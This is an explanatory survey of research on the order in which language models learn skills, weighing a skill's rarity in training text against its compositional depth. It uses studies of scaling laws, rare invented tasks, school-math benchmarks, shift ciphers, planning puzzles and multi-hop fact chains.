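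Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tested the same mechanism on natural-language text. They measured how the correlation between tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). They also measured how uncertainty about the next token falls toward its floor as the number n of preceding tokens grows, with the gap shrinking as n^(−γ). Sampling noise in the correlations falls as P^(−1/2), where P is now the number of training tokens, so a model can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

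For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. The loss of transformers trained from scratch fell at rates consistent with these exponents. With the TinyStories values, ten times as much data makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long.

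The agreement supports the idea that additional data mainly lets a model use longer context, at least up to the few tens of tokens these experiments covered. It supports the hierarchy less strongly, because the formula contains only the two decay rates, and anything that makes correlations fade as a power law would give the same result. The prediction is also not fully independent of what it predicts, since the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models.

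The amount of data needed to learn a level depends on the network as well as on the grammar. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that convolutional networks improve faster with data than transformers do on this kind of grammar, because their connections match the shape of the tree. All these results assume that a network learns a rule as soon as the rule's statistical signal stands out from the noise. Experiments support this assumption on fixed, unambiguous trees, but real sentences have trees of varying shapes. Cagnetta and colleagues proved a version of the assumption in 2023 for a simplified network trained by gradient descent, and in 2024 Cagnetta and Wyart noted that a proof for deep networks was still missing.

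### Features ranked by utility

The hierarchy formulas concern the amount of data and assume a network with more capacity than it needs. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied model size instead. They asked why large models learn tasks that small ones fail to learn even with unlimited data, although a small model may well have enough capacity for any one of these tasks.

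The toy network receives 1,024 random numbers, compresses them into N numbers, where N is the network's width, and uses those to compute the target values for one of 32 regression tasks. Each task has its own features, which are directions in the input, and some features explain more of the variance in the target values than others. All the tasks compete for space in the same N numbers.

The utility of a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by the variance it explains. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up half of the examples, another makes up 5%, and in both tasks the features explain variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.5, 0.125, 0.056 and 0.031. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fourth,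 and the best network of width three keeps only features of the common task.

The critical width for a rare feature is the smallest width at which that feature is at least as useful as the least useful feature the model retains for common tasks. In the example, the critical width is four. Below it, an update towards the rare feature displaces a more useful one, which raises the average loss, and later updates reverse the change.

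In the experiments, the frequencies of the 32 tasks followed a power law, and the network trained for 100,000 steps. Wider networks learned rarer tasks, at close to the predicted widths. In a simplified version with one feature per task, a network of width N learned the N most common tasks. Training ten times longer did not help. The loss on tasks beyond a network's capacity stayed near that of always predicting the average, and the loss curves did not bend downwards.

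This ordering resembles that of the quantization model, in which networks also learn first whatever reduces the average loss most. A task is more complex if it needs more features. In the main experiment, every task needed five features to explain 90% of its variance. When the researchers varied this number from 2 to 12, frequency alone no longer predicted the order. The most complex task was also the rarest, but its third feature was useful enough that the network learned that feature before the later features of some more common tasks. Utility still predicted the total loss.

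A complex task in this model has many independent features, none of which builds on another, so its complexity differs from compositional depth. The sweep always made the rarest tasks the most complex, so it did not test the formula's prediction for how a common, complex task compares with a rare, simple one.

### Forgetting between rare examples

The ranking describes where a network ends up, but not how it retains a task that appears in a fraction of a percent of its examples. Huang and colleagues illustrate retention with one neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare. An example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task. Each common example that follows turns it partway back, so after G of them e^(−2ηG) of the gain remains, where η is the training step size. With η = 0.001, about 82% of the gain survives 100 common examples and 14% survives 1,000.

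To test this in the 32-task network, the researchers withheld the rare task for G steps, then gave the network one batch with enough rare examples to keep the total the same for every G. Narrow networks learned the rare task after each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

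Width helps because the gradient of a task shrinks as the network learns it. A wide network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which their updates are too weak to overwrite the rare features. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so their updates keep overwriting the rare features. The Domino effect that Liu and colleagues described has a related cause, since a rare skill advances once the gradient of a common skill has faded.

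### Rare tasks inside language-model training

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo, an open language-model design, in five sizes from about 4 million to about 4 billion parameters. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of one of two invented tasks. For these tasks, the researchers picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In modular addition, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers held out half for testing.

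Because the tasks are invented, the researchers knew exactly how often they appeared in the training data, which is hardly possible for a natural skill. The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10^−3 to 2.4 × 10^−8, or from roughly a thousand examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a model was trained on only about 5,000 examples in total.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and also answered the withheld examples correctly, so they had done more than memorise the training examples. The more often the comparison task appeared, the earlier a model learned it. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models, at the higher frequencies, went through grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones.

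The effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared in training. When the comparison task came up 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on it for a given loss on ordinary text, and size only made learning more efficient. At one example per batch, the smaller models diverged from this pattern one after another as their loss on the task levelled off, while that of the larger models kept falling. Larger models also reached a lower loss on the task for the same training compute. Training a small model for longer is therefore a poor substitute for using a larger one when a skill is this rare, at least within the range of these runs.

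The gap experiment gave a result similar to the toy version's. The researchers inserted one comparison example in every batch, or 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large ones left the models with a higher loss on the task, even though the total number of examples was the same.

The researchers also looked for interference directly in the gradients. For the first-layer neurons that mattered most to the comparison task, they measured the cosine similarity between the training updates and the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction, a large and erratic overlap. In the model with a billion parameters, the average was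 below 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore moved the small model's task neurons about at random, but left the large model's nearly undisturbed in that direction.

These are some of the cleanest results on rarity in language-model training, because the researchers set the frequency themselves, but they are not evidence for the joint effect of frequency and complexity. Huang and colleagues write in a footnote that the complexity of a natural task is hard to define, so they varied only frequency in the OLMo runs. They summarize the results by saying that only the larger OLMo models learn "the infrequent and complex tasks", but those runs can't support the claim about complexity, which rests on the toy network.

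To compare model sizes, the researchers looked at the invented comparison task at a frequency of 2.4 × 10^−6 and at the invented modular addition task at 7.8 × 10^−3, more than 3,000 times higher. Modular addition does seem to need far more examples, but this is only weak evidence for an effect of complexity, because the two sets of runs also used contexts of different lengths and the tasks differ in more than complexity. Neither task builds on skills that the model learns from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model has to learn the parts of a composite skill before it can learn the whole.

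### Facts as constraints

In both the hierarchy and the utility ranking, each rule or task has its own frequency. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) instead examines how facts support one another. The networks learn facts of the form "a stands in relation x to b". Each entity has a position in space, and each relation is a displacement, like "one street north" on a map. To learn a fact, the network adjusts the positions and the displacement until following x from a leads to b. A third relation, z, always has the same effect as x followed by a second relation, y. The network has to discover this law, and is tested on whether it can answer questions about z that were not in its training facts.

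"Training evidence" here means the full list of facts, including repeats, treated as a set of linear equations about positions and displacements. Rydel splits these equations into independent components, each a particular combination of positions and displacements. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the facts constrain that combination. Repeating a fact raises the eigenvalues of the components it affects, and so does adding other facts about the same positions. A component's eigenvalue therefore combines the effects of frequency and structure.

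In the simplest network, the error along each component shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The error in a law is a sum of such terms:

error(t) = Σ a_k · e^(−λ_k·t/τ)

Here λ_k is the eigenvalue of component k, a_k is that component's contribution to the initial error, t is training time and τ is now a time constant set by the learning rate and the number of facts. A law that relies on weakly constrained components appears late. If a component's eigenvalue is zero, more training on the same facts never removes the error along it.

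Rydel trained networks on 16 laws at once, varying the number of entities behind each law and how often the facts appeared, from once to eight times per epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The simplest network learns the table of positions and displacements directly. Deeper ones represent the same table as a product of two or three matrices, which changes how they learn but not what they can represent. These are the median times at which the fastest and slowest laws became available:

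| Network depth | Fastest law (epochs) | Slowest law (epochs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 21,438 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 1,025 | 2,062 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1,125 | 1,400 | 1.2 |

The theory predicted these times using only the starting parameters and the facts, usually to within one measurement interval of 25 epochs. Given the same evidence, the simplest network learned the laws at times that differed by a factor of five, while the deepest network learned them at nearly the same time. In deeper networks, the components no longer change independently, and progress on one can speed up or slow down another. The timing gap between two skills therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Some of the speed-up may come from the deeper networks' random starting values, which were on a different scale.

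Every law in this experiment combines exactly two relations, so compositional depth is fixed at two, whatever the depth of the network. The 16 laws show that compositions of the same depth can be learned at very different times, but not how a third or fourth step would affect learning.

A second experiment showed a delay in learning that neither frequency nor depth explains. Rydel pretrained networks on facts that used "diagonal" only for pairs of places with no other known connection. By moving those places to match, a network could fit every fact perfectly with any displacement for "diagonal", even one that did not equal one step north plus one step east. After the networks had settled, Rydel added a single fact that joined the two ends of a known path. Within 2,000 epochs, networks of depth 2 and 3 answered all the withheld questions and those of depth 1 answered 77%. Networks that continued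 without the extra fact stayed at 11% or below.

How often the parts are used doesn't help in such a case, because the model knows both parts but lacks the information that connects them. Similarly, a language model could learn a simple skill with common parts late because the text that links those parts appears late or rarely in training. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Rydel's networks are linear, the laws are pure addition, and Rydel chose the 16 settings during development so that their times would differ.

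The linking fact also caused interference. In a third experiment, networks learned two separate groups of entities, and then one added fact placed the groups relative to each other. At first the networks correctly answered about one or fewer of 80 questions that spanned both groups. After 30,000 more epochs, they correctly answered between 78 and 80. But in 468 of 600 runs, the networks lost at least one fact they had known, and they recovered it in all but one of those runs.

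## Which predicts the order of learning in real language models

In artificial tasks, researchers decide how often a skill comes up and how many parts it has. In ordinary text, deep skills are usually also rare, so a useful test needs skills that are one but not the other. Sorting skills by both properties gives four groups:

| Skill | Example | Rarity explanation | Depth explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
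| Shallow and common | Naming the capital of France | Early | Early |
| Shallow and rare | Naming the capital of an obscure district | Late | Early |
| Deep and common | Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32) | Early | Late |
| Deep and rare | Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 | Late | Late |

The two explanations predict different orders only for the two middle rows. The rarity explanation predicts that a model learns the temperature conversion before the obscure capital, and the depth explanation predicts the reverse. The last row is also disputed, because Arora and Goyal's theory implies that if multiplication and addition are common, a model should be able to combine them soon after learning them, however rare the particular combination is.

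In the theories that combine frequency and complexity, a common but deep skill can be learned before or after a rare but shallow one, depending on how much the two differ in frequency and depth. In the parity hierarchy of Minniti and colleagues, about 18 extra levels of depth would delay a skill as much as making it ten times rarer. In Cagnetta and colleagues' grammar with 25 synonyms per symbol, one extra level delays a skill by more than that. A convincing test therefore has to measure both how rare and how deep its skills are.

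Skills that are both deep and common are hard to find. In Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks for training language models, 5% of the examples involve Spanish and 4% involve writing questions, but only 0.2% involve writing questions in Spanish. If a combination does come up often, a network may memorise the result, as people do with 12 × 12, in which case the skill is no longer deep for that network.

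Controlled experiments suggest that rarity and depth of composition can each delay learning on their own. OLMo models learned an invented shallow task later when it was rarer in their training text. Small networks failed to learn a 16-bit parity, even though every example required it, until the researchers added examples of its parts. Neither experiment shows which property matters more for the skills that models learn from ordinary text.

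### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the broadest evidence on the order of learning in real models. In it, Liu and colleagues tested the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in a stable order that is the same across models and follows from how the skills are composed.

Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composite. The simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a single word, naming a country's currency and answering short logic questions. The composite tasks chain two or three simple operations. For example, one turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into English and reverses the letters to get "olleh".

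They ran the tasks on checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, using ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families. The models learned copying first, followed by simple string operations, extracting facts from a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

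With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, which trained on very different mixtures, one oriented towards natural language and the other towards code. This agreement may still fit the rarity explanation, which says that the order depends on the mixture of training text. Nearly all the tasks concern everyday English, simple facts and small numbers, and if both mixtures contain plenty of ordinary text, the relative frequencies of these skills may be much the same in each.

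Model size seems to have changed the order more than the data did. The order in which the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 learned tasks had a correlation of 0.92 with that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, which is from an older family trained on different data, but only 0.72 with that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In the quantization model, size shouldn't change the order, only how far a network gets through it. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because all the tasks a model never learned share last place in its order, and weaker models have more of them.

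The agreement between models also depends on the fixed threshold. With the relative threshold, half of each model's own best accuracy, the correlation for one pair of models was only 0.09. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to weak models, but the fixed threshold may also overstate how well models agree on timing, because it mixes when a model starts to improve on a task with the level it eventually reaches. Different models might do poorly on the same tasks without learning them at similar times.

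### Parts before wholes

Liu and colleagues checked whether composite tasks appeared after their parts. In 54 of the 76 cases they counted, the composite appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of its parts, which they call a weak inversion, and in 3 it appeared before both, which they call a strong inversion.

The 54 cases do little to decide between the explanations, because a model that learned strictly by frequency would also learn the component tasks before the rarer composite task. Liu and colleagues report no measure of how often each task comes up in the training text, so they did not control for frequency.

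Some of the 54 cases may also agree with the hypothesis almost by default. A composite that appears at the same checkpoint as its parts counts as agreeing, and the researchers sampled only about 20 checkpoints per model. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve reversing the letters of a word, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training, so they couldn't appear before their parts. Why models fail at reversal is open to dispute. Reversal adds a step, but reversed words such as "gninnur" are also extremely rare in text, and a model that reads whole words as single tokens doesn't see the letters it has to reverse.

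The inversions, in which a network learns a composite before its parts, are more interesting because both explanations rule them out in their simplest forms. Under the depth explanation, a network must have the parts before it can use them, and under the rarity explanation, the parts have had at least as much practice as the composite. An inversion could still happen if the network doesn't use the intended parts. In the hierarchical parity task, networks often learned a composite directly from the bits if the examples asked for it often enough. A language model could likewise learn to write "RUNNING" in a headline without first learning a general rule for capital letters. That would help the rarity explanation, because when a network learns a composite would depend on the composite's own frequency and not on that of its supposed parts.

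Some tests of the parts may simply have been harder than they look. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. Liu and colleagues' example of the simple task uses a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites that end in a first letter start from a single word. If the simple test is more confusing, a model could pass the composite first without having learned anything out of order. Some tests are also short, with 26 questions each for upper and lower case and 20 for reversing a string, so a few lucky answers could make a model seem to learn a task one checkpoint early.

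The simple tasks are better evidence about rarity than the composite tasks. They were designed to have no parts, yet models learned them at very different times, with word translation and world knowledge well after string operations. Compositional depth can't explain differences among tasks of the same depth, but frequency can, since predicting text requires copying a name far more often than recalling a particular country's currency. However, the simple tasks include two- and three-step arithmetic, which has real depth and which models learned late.

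Completing the test requires the missing frequencies, which are hard to get. A search engine can't count how often text requires a skill, so researchers count words instead. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's exposure to concepts such as "concise wording and clarity" by counting the words and word pairs of the concept's name in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. The paper calls this a coarse proxy because it counts uses of common English words as exposure to the concept itself. Most models' training text is also not public, so researchers have to use Dolma in its place.

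Liu and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would learn a composite task without testing the model on it. They recorded the network's internal activity while it answered each task correctly and condensed this into a function vector that represents the task. They then used the learning curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict the curve of a composite they had left out. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks to make predictions, the average error rose from about 11 to about 24 percentage points of accuracy.

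They interpret the rise as a sign of a "composition bottleneck" that composite tasks share with one another but not with their parts. If they are right, this would be evidence for depth beyond the order of appearance. But many of the composites are nearly the same, such as translating a word into French and capitalising it, or translating it into French and writing it in lower case. Leaving out the tasks most similar to the one being predicted would make any such prediction worse, even if there were no bottleneck.

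### The order of school mathematics

School mathematics curricula arrange skills by which ones depend on others. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated 4,900 problems from 44 standards in the Common Core, the curriculum that most US states use from kindergarten to eighth grade. Each standard describes one ability, such as adding within 5 or solving a pair of linear equations. The researchers wrote a formal grammar for each standard to produce new problems with known answers, then used GPT-4 to turn these into word problems.

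They then tested checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. After 28,000 training steps, it did best on a kindergarten standard, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it scored 37% on that standard and also did well, relative to its low scores overall, on two first-grade standards that involve word problems with numbers up to 20. Mishra later repeated the analysis with Poesia and Noah Goodman on checkpoints of Olmo published by its developer, the institute Ai2. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that skills tended to appear in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, although the models read their training text in a jumbled order.

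The correlation rules out the explanation that models learn arithmetic before algebra because they read about it first. It does much less to distinguish depth from rarity, because both predict roughly the order of the curriculum. Later grades build on earlier ones, and small sums are also far more common in ordinary text than simultaneous equations.

The cases where models depart from the curriculum order are more informative. About midway through training, the Pythia model started to do well on a sixth-grade standard that asks for the value of simple powers, such as squares and cubes. Its accuracy on most standards from lower grades never reached 30%. The 23 finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 70% accuracy on fourth-grade standards, 59% on fifth-grade standards and 78% on sixth-grade standards. A pupil meets powers only after years of multiplication, but a model can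 memorise the squares and cubes of small numbers as separate facts. This fits the rarity explanation if such facts are common in text. It also fits the depth explanation if depth means the number of steps a network takes, rather than the years of schooling that come before a skill.

Two models of similar overall ability can also have opposite strengths. On a fourth-grade standard for multi-digit arithmetic, Google's Gemma 7B got 94% of the problems right and Microsoft's phi-2 got 22%. On comparing two fractions, phi-2 got 90% and Gemma got 19%. Each skill has the same depth for both models, so depth alone can't explain why the order reverses. The models differ in size and design as well as in training data, but it is hard to see how size would cause this reversal. The mixture of training text is the more likely cause.

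Mishra and colleagues also asked follow-up questions, and phi-2's accuracy at multiplying fractions fell from 57% to 8% when it then had to multiply its result by a third fraction. It tended to multiply all three numerators and denominators instead of starting from its own correct answer. The researchers suggested that conversations of this kind are much rarer in training text. The extra multiplication also adds depth, so either rarity or depth could explain the failure.

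### Predicting ordinary words

All these tests use tasks that researchers chose. Models spend their training predicting ordinary words, and the order in which they improve at that is easier to tie to frequency. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) followed models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through more than 1,400 checkpoints on over 110,000 tokens of English. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probability the models assigned to each word: the word's overall frequency, its n-gram probability (how likely it is after the few words before it, estimated from counts), and its similarity in meaning to the context.

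During training, the models' predictions came to match the counts for longer and longer sequences of words. The same phases appeared in transformers and two other network designs, Mamba and RWKV, and with two different training collections. This suggests that the order comes more from the statistics of text than from what is hard for a particular kind of network to compute. But it can't show that rarity matters more than depth. A particular sequence of five words can't occur more often than the pairs of words inside it, and predicting from it also means combining more of the context, so rarity and complexity increase together, as they do elsewhere.

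In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang (2026) estimated when models learn individual tokens by fitting an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token, in more than a hundred training runs with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Most of the improvement on a token fell within a short stretch of training, and the distribution of these learning times reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve, whether the scale was steps, data or parameters. Michaud and colleagues had found more gradual improvement when they compared Pythia models of different sizes. A test of the two explanations needs learning times for individual tokens, but it also needs separate measurements of how rare and how complicated each token's pattern is, since either could make a token late.

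### One procedure with different shifts

A cleaner approach is to keep the procedure the same and change only how familiar it is. In a shift cipher, the sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the reader shifts back. The procedure is the same for any shift, but internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

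In one example from this paper, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." If anything, depth would make the shift of 12 easier, since a model that counts back letter by letter needs one step fewer. In the paper's test of the temperature-like formulas in the table above, GPT-4 correctly converted 328 degrees Celsius to 622.4 Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It scored 42% at translating sentences into the most common variant of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% with a rare variant.

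These tests compare a finished model's performance on different tasks, not the times at which it learned them. Still, if a model of a given size can do one variant but not the other, the second counts here as the later skill because it needs more scale to pass the same test. For skills of equal depth, rarity delays learning.

McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is, regardless of how common the task is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ciphers correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. If GPT-4 had mastered these procedures, its accuracy should not have depended on the content. It was evidently combining an unreliable procedure with a good prediction of the likely text. A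 researcher who tests only likely answers would therefore conclude that a model learned the skill earlier than it did.

Shift ciphers can also fill all four rows of the table, which is why Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose them for *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. A larger shift takes more intermediate steps, but a shift's frequency in text does not depend simply on its size, since 1, 3 and 13 are common and most others are rare. So a shift of 1 is shallow and common, 2 is shallow and rare, 13 is deep and common, and 12 is deep and rare. The researchers had models write out their steps and found three influences on accuracy: the probability of the answer, memorisation of the common shifts, and noise that builds up with the number of steps. Frequency and depth therefore both affected accuracy.

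The shift of 13 shows how frequency and depth can interact. A model that has seen this shift thousands of times doesn't need to count through the alphabet, because it can store the 26 pairs of letters as a table, with A standing for N, B for O and so on. Frequent exposure can therefore reduce the task from thirteen steps to one, as well as giving the model practice in the longer procedure.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They compared common and rare variants of five tasks, such as forming acronyms from the first letter of each word (common) or the second (rare). Earlier models had done much worse on some of the rare variants, but o1-preview did about as well on them as on the common ones.

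Accuracy can't show a gap between common and rare variants of a task when a model gets nearly everything right, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When o1 sorted lists in which every word began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in the less common reverse order. On ciphers with unlikely answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with 12. The number of reasoning tokens also showed differences that the scores did not. o1 formed 100% of the common acronyms and 99.9% of the rare ones correctly, but it used far more tokens on the rare ones. In the usual versions of Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, the common and rare variants took almost the same number of tokens.

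Accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, rising on ciphers from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training a model to reason can reduce its dependence on probability but might not remove it.

The result for rare variants suggests that rarity mainly delays a model's ability to answer directly, which takes practice with the particular shift. A model that can write out intermediate steps can break an unfamiliar shift into familiar operations on single letters, using more tokens but making fewer errors. The rarity of the whole task then matters less, provided that the parts are common, much as Arora and Goyal would expect. The model can still make a mistake at any step.

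### Long solutions and short ones

That risk is at the centre of a dispute about puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. N disks take 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present.

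Models could produce more than 100 correct moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but their performance on River Crossing mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. If depth is the number of moves in the shortest solution, this is the reverse of what the depth explanation predicts. The rarity explanation predicts this result if the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise in programming courses, is much more familiar to the models. Checker Jumping also points towards familiarity. The models failed at it earlier than at the Tower of Hanoi, although it takes fewer moves, and its solution seems to be less familiar.

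Critics soon found that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of people the boat holds. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross. The Apple researchers had included larger puzzles and counted the models' failures on them. They replied that they had since restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and that the collapse came much earlier, at three. The reply is sound on that point. The puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two can be solved in eleven moves, so the failure there still needs an explanation.

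*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so the player never has to search. A short planning puzzle may offer many options at each turn, most of which lead nowhere. In a river crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, there are 21 possible boatloads for the first crossing alone, and the player has to check each against the rule about agents. The *Comment* also reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. These models therefore knew the procedure but failed to carry it out move by move, as Koplow and colleagues later found with hidden formulas.

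One of the Apple experiments makes it harder to attribute all the failures to unfamiliarity. The researchers put the solution algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the models only had to follow them. The models did no better and failed at about the same puzzle sizes. If they had failed because they hadn't met the procedure before, the prompt should have helped at least somewhat. Reading an algorithm once may not substitute for thousands of training examples, but the result fits better with errors in execution.

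If errors on different moves are independent, a model that completes the 127 moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle half of the time makes a mistake on about 0.5% of them. A model that completes the 11 moves of a River Crossing puzzle less than half of the time makes a mistake on more than 6%, a rate at least eleven times as high. Search, constraint checking and unfamiliarity could each explain the difference, and the puzzles vary all three at once, so the cipher tests are better evidence on rarity. Still, the puzzles show that a skill's depth can't be inferred from the length of its solution, because the error rate per move differs so much between tasks.

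## How much each added step costs, and how training can lower the price

Estimates of what one more step requires range from 14% more training in the parity hierarchy of Minniti and colleagues to 25 times the data in one version of the grammar of Cagnetta and colleagues. Experiments on chains of facts help explain this range. The increase depends on how many alternatives each step adds and on what the model has already learned, and it is much smaller if the model can write down its intermediate results.

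### Chains of facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small language models on facts about invented people. The larger version of the task has 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". Each relation links a person to a random member of the next group. The training text states every link ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and includes questions that chain several links. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" takes two hops, because the model has to identify Robert and then find his teacher. It must answer immediately, without writing Robert's name. The researchers tested the models on questions that were not in the training text.

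The models had the design of the smallest GPT-2 and started from random parameters. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, half of all possible ones, a model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Accuracy was 2.5% after training on the same number of three-hop questions and 2.0% with four-hop questions. The researchers then raised the number of training questions in steps until accuracy passed 80%, and did the same in a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations.

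| Hops | Possible questions, 20 relations | Training questions needed | Possible questions, 10 relations | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 500,000 | 80,000 |

With 20 relations, each additional hop took ten times as many questions. With 10 relations, it took four or five times as many. In both worlds the factor is about half the number of relations, which resembles the result for the grammar, where the factor depends on the number of synonyms. Three chain lengths are too few to establish a formula, though, and the researchers tried only a few amounts of data for each.

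Adding a hop lengthens the chain and also multiplies the number of possible questions. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues used the same first two relations in every four-hop question. The models then needed only 20,000 questions to learn the task, and that number rose quickly as the researchers allowed more relations in those two positions. They concluded that the amount of training data needed depends more on the number of combinations than on the number of facts to be chained. The test doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a network trained on the same first two relations every time can learn where they lead from each starting person and treat those two hops as one.

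If the conclusion holds, depth increased the amount of training data needed here mainly because it made each combination rare. The facts were no rarer in the four-hop task than in the two-hop task. This still counts against the idea that a model can combine skills with little extra training once it has learned them, since the networks had seen every fact but failed on new combinations until they had trained on many others. Yao and colleagues found the same need for extra data when they started from a pretrained GPT-2 and when they used versions with up to 770 million parameters, but even those are tiny by current standards.

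### One pass through the layers

A transformer computes each token in a forward pass, a single run through its layers in which each layer works on the results of the layers below. The network must identify Robert before it can find his teacher, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. The number of layers therefore limits how many lookups can follow one another. A fact stored only in the early layers can't be used for a later lookup, because the computation has already passed those layers by the time the network has identified whom to look up.

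Yao and colleagues confirmed that their four-hop model worked this way. They replaced the activity at one layer with activity from a question whose chain differed in only one person, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Changing the first person affected the answer most at layer 1 and hardly at all at deeper layers. Changing the second affected it mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later people affected it at still deeper layers.

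They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L that a transformer needs for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

where p is the number of bits with which the network stores each value, d is the width of its layers and H is the number of attention heads per layer. In these questions the relations come before the person's name, so the network has to pack the whole chain of relations into the activity it computes before it reads the name. That activity can hold only so many bits. The proof assumes that where the network directs its attention doesn't depend on the person, and the bound applies to the worst possible set of relations.

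The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is very loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16 bits per value, it requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops, so it can't explain why four hops are hard for a 12-layer network. The observed layer-by-layer lookup is better evidence that deeper composition uses more layers.

### Whether models compute the intermediate result

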